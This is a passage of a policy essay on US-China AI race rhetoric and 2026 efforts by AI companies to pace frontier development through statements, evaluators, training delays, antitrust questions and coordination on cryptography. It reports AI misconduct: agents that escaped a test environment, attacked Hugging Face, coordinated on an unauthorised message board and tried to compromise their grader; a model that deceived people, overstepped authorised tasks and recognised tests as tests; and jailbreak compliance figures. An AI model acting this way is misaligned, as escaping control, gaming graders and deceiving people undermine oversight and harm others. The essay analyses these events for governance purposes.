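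The language of national rivalry has its clearest influence on American arguments about regulation. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, told voters that it would "let China take the lead on AI". When R1 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks said it proved that Trump had been right to revoke Joe Biden's order on AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice domestic regulation, and quotes senators from both parties who used such talk at a hearing in May 2025. Altman told the same hearing that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". These examples show that politicians and companies find the language useful, but not that it decided the outcome, since opponents of regulation have plenty of other arguments. A literature review, *Analysing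 the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, finds that the story is driven largely by officials and policy commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security, so companies are not its only source.

The effect on China is less certain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. One Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that the first line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. But Americans have talked about a race since 2017 without provoking any known Chinese AGI project. Export controls have probably affected Chinese behaviour more than this talk has.

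### Would a bigger American lead make AI safer?

Anthropic argues that close competition with China would push companies in both countries to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It also says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Under a common jailbreaking method, it says, one version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures come from critics and a US government centre, but the gap in compliance is large.

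Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this argument. In the model, the leading team's safety is limited to its lead over a rival divided by that rival's enmity, and with several rivals the lowest limit applies. But these leads are between teams rather than countries, and the team just behind an American developer is usually American.

Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.5, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1. The limits on the leader's safety are 0.2 and 0.3, so the leader chooses 0.2. If export controls double the Chinese rival's gap to 0.6, the leader still chooses 0.2. But if the American rival's enmity falls to 0.1, its limit rises to 1, and the Chinese rival's limit becomes the lower one. Doubling the Chinese rival's gap then raises the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6. By this reasoning, a national lead makes the leader more cautious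 only if American developers stop racing one another, and the distillation alliance does nothing to bring that about.

The size of the existing lead is also disputed. Anthropic estimated in May that the best American models were at least several months ahead, while Trump said in September that the lead was at least a year. If Trump is right, American developers already have roughly the lead that Anthropic wants.

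### The talks of September and November 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice that autumn, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at the first meeting they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold a separate dialogue on AI in November. Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

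On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries wanted to prevent misunderstandings between their systems.

| Date in 2026 | What officials announced | What remained unclear |
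|---|---|---|
| 26 September | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November | What counts as an incident |
| 10 November | Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods | Whether developers would have to use them |
| 19–20 November | Bessent says the leaders agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions | Which decisions count as major, and how anyone would check |
| 20 November | Trump says he and Xi will create "joint guardrails" | What the guardrails are, and when they would apply |

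The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting was vaguer about military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua's report that Xi urged both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) also found no further details of the guardrails, but noted that agreeing to any was a change for Trump.

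The incident channel is the firmest of these commitments, because both governments announced it. It doesn't require either side to slow down, and it could be useful even between hostile countries, since a government that learns quickly that an AI system has escaped its developer's control is less likely to mistake the system's actions for an attack.

Competition continued around the talks. On 16 November, days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent still called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Neither government announced any limit on what OpenAI, DeepSeek or any other developer may build.

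## The 2026 effort to slow development together

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were protecting their revenue when they worked together against Chinese distillation, whereas slowing development puts revenue at risk. In the race models, a developer that slows down alone usually loses the lead to a competitor. Even so, by the end of 2026 leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had all publicly supported some form of pacing, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each held something back.

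### The joint tests of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic began cooperating on a much smaller scale in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed. Both published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests too readily. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

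Each company let a competitor publish criticism of its products, which is unusual in any industry. This required little sacrifice, because the models were already on sale and neither company had to delay anything. They were also quarrelling. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, accusing the company of breaking the terms of service. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told TechCrunch that the cutoff and the published criticism were unrelated.

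A developer deciding whether to slow down wants to know what its rival is training now, so tests of released models are of limited use to it.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and soon reached 1,224. The signatories' only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, meaning AI research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. One such tool would be a way to check that a foreign data centre is not secretly training a model.

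The signers went to government because a company can restrain itself but not its competitors or China, which is the problem that the race models describe. They write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier together.

The 20 signers listed first include Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and senior people at Google and Google DeepMind. Amodei is the only chief executive among them. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

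John Schulman, by then chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need to coordinate. The employees who opposed the Pentagon's demands had reasoned similarly, but they were asking their employers to risk a contract. This statement required nothing of employers, which helps explain why executives signed it too.

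In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz admires the drafting because the letter calls for preparation rather than a slowdown, avoids words such as "pause", and doesn't spell out the worst dangers. People who disagree about how soon to act, or whether to act at all, could therefore sign the same text. This also means that the 1,171 signatures are strong evidence of support for being able to slow development, but much weaker evidence of support for slowing it.

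### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September, in his essay calling on developers to pace frontier AI development. He gives two reasons for doing so now. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up progress by helping to build better ones. He thinks this has begun across the industry and could outrun developers' ability to understand and control what they build.

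His other reason is the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. They also tried to compromise the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

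He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. He had been insulting OpenAI's leaders in private for years and could easily have used the attack against the company.

His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
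2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Of the three steps, Anthropic committed itself only to letting in outside evaluators. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) explains the economic difference. Letting outsiders in costs money and reduces confidentiality, so it is a believable signal, whereas the other two steps are demands that would also bind Anthropic's competitors. Those steps would bind Anthropic too, and only a limit on everyone avoids putting those who accept it at a disadvantage.

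### Endorsements and commitments

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. Their promises differed considerably. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

| Leader | Endorsement | Commitment |
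|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to pace the frontier | Independent evaluators with employee-level access |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Supported a version of the proposal | None reported |

Altman promised to do the part of the plan that Anthropic had already accepted, which is a small example of one developer matching a rival's safety practice. Musk's three-word statement did not require him to give anything up. Hassabis had stopped running Google DeepMind the month before, so even a firm promise from him would not have determined what Google did.

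The plan depends on the US and Chinese governments, and neither was enthusiastic. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes President Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese state newspaper that called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two countries opened talks on AI later that month but did not agree on any limits on development. Amodei wrote in November that a White House accord had since recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

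### A standards body without the government

The companies also began working together directly. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He compared this to the airline industry, where competitors have shared safety work for decades.

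The three companies plan to create a safety standards body, apparently called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan, who said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

A private body is a long way from the government effort with international reach that the July signers wanted, but it can start sooner. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that companies should set voluntary standards in parallel because laws take time. The body would have no legal power over Meta, xAI or DeepSeek, though, and probably not much over its founders. The comparison with aviation also makes it look stronger than it would be, because airlines share safety lessons under regulators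 who can ground their planes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up

By early December, both companies had done things that cost them time, staff or secrecy.

| Company | Action in 2026 | Likely cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused a large training run after the July attack | A few weeks | OpenAI and outside commentators |
| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | A model planned for October | OpenAI and press reports |
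| Anthropic | Let METR examine internal data and interview staff | Secrecy, and an awkward finding | METR's report, with redactions |
| Anthropic | Delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks | Part of its lead | Its share prospectus |
| Anthropic | Promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days | Slower research | Anthropic only |

Holland & Knight link OpenAI's training pause to the attack on Hugging Face. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez says OpenAI took what seems to be the same pause because its new model, Astra, was so good at hacking. She calls the pause expensive and admirable. But she adds that safety testers then told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half the tests as tests, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

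The shelving of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, looks more decisive. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates it to 28 September and says OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Such a model is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the decision probably delayed the company by weeks rather than months. Still, it withheld a planned model when Anthropic was about to sell shares and the temptation to release something must have been strong.

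METR's access to Anthropic has already produced an uncomfortable result. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would probably not have led with that finding. However, Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might stop the acceleration, along with some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, so the public sees only what the company allows even when evaluators see much more.

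Anthropic announced the training delay and the 14-day wait on 30 November. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

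Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* scornfully argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training start. It also says that Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its share prospectus on 26 October, then presented the delay as safety leadership after the shares were on sale.

The delay is probably real, as Tech Trenches accepts, because a company can face legal penalties for lying to investors in a prospectus. It is harder to know what Anthropic lost by it. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay's effect. Holding back the Mythos model from February to June was a larger sacrifice that attracted less attention. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei had said it probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months.

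### How much time the delays buy

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair in Anthropic's case, since six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

The delay achieves very little for the rest of the world. The next day, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A delay at one company leaves its competitors free to proceed, and Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research.

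The waiting period could matter more because it applies to every new frontier model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In their simulations, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If OpenAI reached superintelligence first without waiting, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by even less than the model suggests.

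Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment, which means making models reliably act as people intend. None of these measures would provide close to that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Eli Lifland, who wrote the AI Futures Project's response, thinks even the two years would be too short. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.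 They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. An American slowdown can be enough for someone who expects to solve alignment in a year or two, but anyone who expects it to take a decade would need China to slow down too.

These estimates come from models with many debatable assumptions, so the figure of 37 days is only rough. But it is probably true that Anthropic would lose a lot while everyone else would be delayed very little, and this is the best argument for acting jointly.

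### The antitrust obstacle

A joint slowdown may be illegal under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. The public statements alone seem to be weak evidence, since competitors may reach the same opinion separately and American courts usually require more than parallel behaviour. Lehane's remark that the companies had already been cooperating for weeks may interest the plaintiffs more, though companies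 can cooperate on safety without agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on the rate of progress. According to Kitson, Chris Lehane told the Washington briefing that ensuring collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption. They can both be right, because companies can share a technique for catching deceptive models without agreeing on when to release anything, while the limits Amodei had in mind are much closer to what the law forbids.

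In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse but also propose a way to structure safety talks. A bill from senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let companies share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Judging by Kitson's description, the bill would help the alliance against distillation more than it would help a slowdown.

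The law therefore makes it harder for companies to exchange the promises that would make a slowdown easier to trust, but it doesn't forbid a company to slow down on its own after seeing a rival do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain pacing by watching and responding to each other, without signing an agreement. Evaluators at each company could provide some of the information this requires by publishing their findings. Redactions would make pacing harder to sustain because they limit what rivals can see.

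### Who gains from a slowdown?

Many critics suspect that the companies want a slowdown because they would profit from it. A leader that persuades everybody to slow down keeps its lead, and a rich company can follow costly rules more easily than a newcomer can. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this case and also questions the evaluators' independence. One evaluator, METR, counts among its funders Open Philanthropy, which Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

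In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he says, but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's share sale. Karpf's main complaint is about enforcement. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, and Karpf answers that those supervisors matter only because a government backs them with heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. He also expects that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers on a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for jobs there.

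There are several replies:

- Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July statement, writes in O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because the alternative is frightening.
- In November, Amodei asked for laws that would bind Anthropic, including mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance.
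- He also opposed shielding companies from lawsuits and said states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points, though he considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.
- Musk backed the September essay even though freezing the order of the race would hurt xAI, which was behind. (Since he promised nothing, this is weak evidence.)

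O'Callahan's point is true of many signers but doesn't answer Karpf, who accepts that they are sincere but worries about their incentives. Amodei's support for liability and stricter state laws answers him better, because a company that only wanted to protect itself would ask for the opposite. But that support doesn't make the present evaluators more independent, and Anthropic can still decide how much those evaluators publish. Karpf seems to be right about the voluntary scheme and less right about what Amodei wants to replace it with.

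### The statement on cryptography

By early December, the two companies' models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, and the companies had told the US government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

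The companies responded on 5 December in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The statement shows OpenAI and Anthropic coordinating on something that either could have used to embarrass the other. But restricting findings is much easier than slowing a company's main business, so it doesn't show that they could manage a general slowdown. They also had a reason to cooperate, since both were dealing with the same agency and neither would want to look less responsible than its rival. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. Her reason, which is also the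 usual objection to pacing, was that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

### Why it happened in 2026

A shared danger best explains the timing. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's list of incidents. A developer whose own models had done something similar could not convincingly blame the problem on a rival's incompetence. The incidents also turned existing public anger about data centres into concern about AI safety, according to a discussion in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, and an Anthropic employee's widely shared resignation contributed to this shift.

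The July statement fits this explanation less well. It came out only a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and collecting more than a thousand signatures across several companies probably took longer than that. It is about automated research and doesn't mention the attack. The staff seem to have been reacting mainly to the acceleration they could see at work, while the incidents did more to influence their bosses.

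Shared professional identity helps explain why employees acted about six weeks before most of the chief executives, and why they could act together across companies. It can't explain why they waited until 2026, because the same profession existed in 2024. The Pentagon letter had shown how little staff solidarity can achieve when a contract is at stake.

Fear of regulation probably contributed. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced around the time of the July statement and which included a power to order emergency shutdowns. By late November, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A developer facing a possible ban has good reason to suggest a slowdown instead. But Congress was unlikely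 to pass anything in 2026 and the president was hostile to restrictions, so a company whose only motive was fear of regulation could have kept quiet.

Danger explains the leaders' statements better than their actions. Google and Meta had incidents of their own, but neither is known to have delayed a model because of them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most bitter feud, did delay models because of their incidents.
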